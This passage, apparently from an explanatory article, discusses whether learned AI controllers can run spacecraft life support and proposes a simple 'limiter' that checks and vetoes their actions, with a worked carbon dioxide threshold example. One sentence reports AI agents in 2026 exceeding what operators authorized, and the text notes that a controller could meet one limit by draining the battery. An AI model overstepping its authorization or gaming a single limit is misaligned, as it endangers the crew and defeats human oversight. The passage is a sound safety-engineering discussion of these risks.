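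This makes a good case for giving a crew access to such a model, but a weaker one for letting it act. A model cannot identify a contaminant that no instrument can detect, and someone must specify which risks the crew would accept. Its skill at mathematics or games is also weak evidence of how often it would misread a pressure sensor. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents went beyond what their operators had authorized, so engineers cannot assume that a capable model will keep to its instructions.

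Testing alone cannot settle the question, because of the statistical limits described earlier. A learned controller also has no line of code that corresponds to a requirement such as the repair lock. Engineers can correct a bad decision by training the controller further, but this may change its behavior in situations they have already tested.

Official guidance reflects these difficulties. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning for aircraft covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. It leaves more autonomous systems and reinforcement learning for later. The agency asks developers to define the conditions in which a system will operate and to show that their training data represent those conditions. The European body for space standards also published a handbook on machine learning in 2024, but its handbooks only give advice.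 NASA's 2023 guidance for crewed vehicles, described earlier, is about software in general, but its demands make sense for a learned controller too.

The European approach is reasonable for a system that recognizes runways, but it is poorly suited to a general model on a distant ship, because the main reason for using such a model is to handle conditions that nobody managed to define.

### Putting a simple controller in charge of the limits

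Engineers can avoid trusting the learned controller completely by placing a simpler program, called a limiter, between it and the equipment. When the controller proposes an action, the limiter checks whether a backup could still keep the crew safe if that action turned out badly. If so, the limiter allows the action. Otherwise it rejects the action and starts the backup. Because the limiter is small, engineers can check it thoroughly, perhaps with a mathematical proof.

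For carbon dioxide in the 100-cubic-metre cabin, the limiter could allow the learned controller to leave the removal unit off as long as

p + e + g(t₁ + t₂) ≤ 3 mmHg

Here p is the reading, e is the largest sensor error, g is the fastest rise the limiter has to allow for, t₁ is the time until its next check, and t₂ is the time the backup needs to start. For simplicity, this treats 3 mmHg as a firm ceiling, not as an hourly average. Suppose e is 0.2 mmHg, the limiter checks every five minutes, and the backup needs 30 minutes. If the crew produce carbon dioxide at the average rate, g is about 0.7 mmHg an hour, and the limiter must step in when the reading reaches

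3 − 0.2 − 0.7 × 35/60 ≈ 2.4 mmHg

But if three people are asleep and one is exercising hard, the gas rises by about 1.6 mmHg an hour, and the threshold falls to about 1.9 mmHg. The air in the example cabin starts at 2.3 mmHg, so a limiter that always allowed for hard exercise would start the backup immediately, and the learned controller would never make the decision. Assuming average activity instead would restrict the learned controller less, but the limiter could then act too late.

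The limiter doesn't need a list of everything that might make the learned controller propose a bad action. A wrong reward, a strange sensor pattern and a programming error all lead to the same check. That is a large saving, but the designers still have to specify several things:

- the limit itself, including how it changes in an emergency
- how wrong the sensors can be, and how quickly conditions can worsen
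- what the backup can do, how long it takes to start, and what power it needs
- when the backup must not start, such as while an astronaut is repairing it
- what to do if no available action is safe

Each hazard needs its own limit. If the limiter protects only the air, the learned controller can keep carbon dioxide low by draining the battery. If the designers add a minimum battery charge, a failed solar array may make it impossible to respect both limits, so they have to decide in advance which one takes priority. The limiter also depends on its sensors, so the blocked duct from the earlier two-module example would make it fail too.
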